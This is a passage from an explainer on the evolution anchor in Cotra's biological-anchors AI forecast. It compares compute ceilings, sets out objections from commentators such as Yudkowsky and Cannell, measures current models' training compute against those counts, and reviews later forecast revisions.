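| Ceiling (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude below it | Probability for each | Probability for the next four | Halfway point (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^35 | 8.3 | 12% | 48% | 7 × 10^30 |
| 10^41 | 14.3 | 7% | 28% | 7 × 10^33 |

Lowering the ceiling a millionfold lowers the halfway point a thousandfold and raises the chance of success within the next four orders of magnitude from about a quarter to almost half. That increase is much larger than the few percentage points in Cotra's model.

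The example assumes, however, that 10^35 FLOP would certainly be enough. Suppose someone is only 60% sure of this and puts the other 40% on amounts between 10^35 and 10^41. Each order of magnitude below 10^35 then gets 7.2%, almost the same as with a ceiling of 10^41. The lower count brings the forecast forward only for someone who is confident that a developer could succeed without using compute on failed lineages.

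Another commenter objected that this ceiling applies to a method developers won't use. Neural networks might stop improving at some size and never reach general intelligence, regardless of how much computation evolution used. The commenter asked what would change in the argument if the ceiling were 10^60.

The first commenter answered that a slow method often gives a useful hint about how long a faster one will take. For traditional algorithms, such as those for problems on networks, cutting the number of steps from 10^40 to 10^30 seemed routine. Estimates based on machine learning also cover much of the range up to 10^40, and a much higher ceiling would make it more plausible that they are too low. The commenter presented the equal spread as a starting point that other evidence should change. Forecasters now have a good deal of other evidence, so the height of the ceiling should matter less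 than it does in the table.

### The objection that neither count matters

Yudkowsky rejected the anchor altogether. He argued that people who design AI use computation so differently from evolution that comparing the two is pointless. He called a figure of 10^43 computations, somewhat more than Cotra's, "just not a relevant fact". A human brain runs on about 20 watts, he noted, but that doesn't mean human-level AI will arrive when technology can supply 20 watts.

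Karnofsky replied that people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, which makes the figure relevant as a soft upper bound. He thought it perfectly reasonable to reject the figure as a median. He would also take an estimate based on power consumption seriously if AI reliably improved as it used more power and had reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. He thought computation came much closer than power to meeting conditions like these.

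A commenter who sympathised with Yudkowsky accepted that a sufficiently detailed simulation of evolution would be enough, but saw no use for it in predicting dates because the compute required was so vast and the necessary level of detail so uncertain. Another thought the two searches had more in common than Yudkowsky allowed, since engineers know about brains and deep learning partly imitates them.

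Jacob Cannell made a different objection in Ege Erdil's LessWrong discussion of luck and the evolution anchor. Cannell argued that a good theory of AI progress should fit the progress so far, and that one based on evolution's total computation completely fails to explain the success of deep learning. He preferred to compare AI systems with brain regions that do similar work, and to predict progress from the compute needed to train a network of similar size. Erdil replied that the evolution anchor is an upper bound, not a central estimate. He also thought that six to seven orders of magnitude of growth in training compute over the previous decade was weak evidence against a requirement of around 10^40 FLOP.

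Cannell's objection is strong against using either count as a best estimate of what developers will need. Using a count as an upper bound doesn't require an explanation of why deep learning works, so this objection doesn't rule it out, and neither does Yudkowsky's. The count of every animal with a nervous system is the safer upper bound, so neither objection gives forecasters a reason to replace it with the count of human ancestors only.

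### How far current models are from each count

Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch also estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude below 8 × 10^35 | Orders of magnitude below 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (2019) | 10^23 | 12.9 | 18.0 |
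| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 11.5 | 16.6 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 9.2 | 14.3 |

Some models released in 2026 have probably used more, but companies don't always disclose the figures. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the largest estimates up to August 2026 and finds that growth is still exponential. If growth has stayed at fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, one order of magnitude closer to both counts.

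If training compute grew fivefold a year, training runs would go from Grok 4's size to the lineage-only count of 8 × 10^35 FLOP in about 13 years, and to the all-animal count of 10^41 in about 20. Growth is unlikely to last that long. Today's AI chips perform around 10^12 FLOP per joule, so even the lineage-only count would take more than a thousand years of the world's current energy use.

Data centers built in the next few years won't come close to supplying either count. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site to be able to do more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. Epoch AI considers runs longer than about nine months uneconomical. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so nine months at that site would yield about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, which is seven orders of magnitude below the lineage-only count and twelve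 below Cotra's.

### Revisions and retrospectives

Cotra's original median for transformative AI was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. She now works at METR, which measures AI systems' abilities partly by how long the tasks they complete would take a human expert. In January 2026 she published forecasts for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence, including a 10% chance that AI research and development would be nearly fully automated by the end of the year. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), on the same blog, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

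Scott Alexander's retrospective for Astral Codex Ten found the premises of Cotra's report "impressively correct" but its conclusion twenty years too late. The version on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) says a forecast centred on the 2050s is no longer plausible, and that most current discussion is about dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* is more critical, arguing that estimating the compute needed was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

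The choice of which animals to count changes the overall probabilities by only a few percentage points, so it can't explain an error of twenty years. Other inputs matter much more. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, recalls putting his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet around the time of the report and getting a median of about 2030.

More recent forecasts have replaced the biological estimates with measurements of AI systems. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project uses METR's task lengths to estimate the compute needed for an AI that could replace a company's programmers. Ahuja and Schmidt wrote in 2023 that the biological anchors were becoming less informative because forecasters could extrapolate from current trends.

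### What current models show about the two counts

AI has advanced using far less computation than either count. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra reports that AI proved dozens of theorems, which led her to revisit her prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Such results make it less likely that developers need anything like evolution's computation, which is a reason to give the evolution anchor less weight.

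A successful training run would give little reason to prefer one count over the other. If a run of 10^28 FLOP produced transformative AI, that would be consistent with a ceiling of either 10^35 or 10^41 FLOP. Under the equal-spread rule, success at that level is about 1.7 times as likely with the lower ceiling. This is weak evidence, and it concerns how much compute engineers need rather than what animals contributed.

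Language models also don't repeat evolution's search. They learn from text and code that people wrote, so they start with the products of human intelligence, whereas evolution started with a few nerve cells. A simulation that began with simple nervous systems and reached general intelligence with 10^37 FLOP would be much better evidence, because it would show that a rerun doesn't need the whole biosphere's computation. But it would take about 20 billion times as much compute as training Grok 4.
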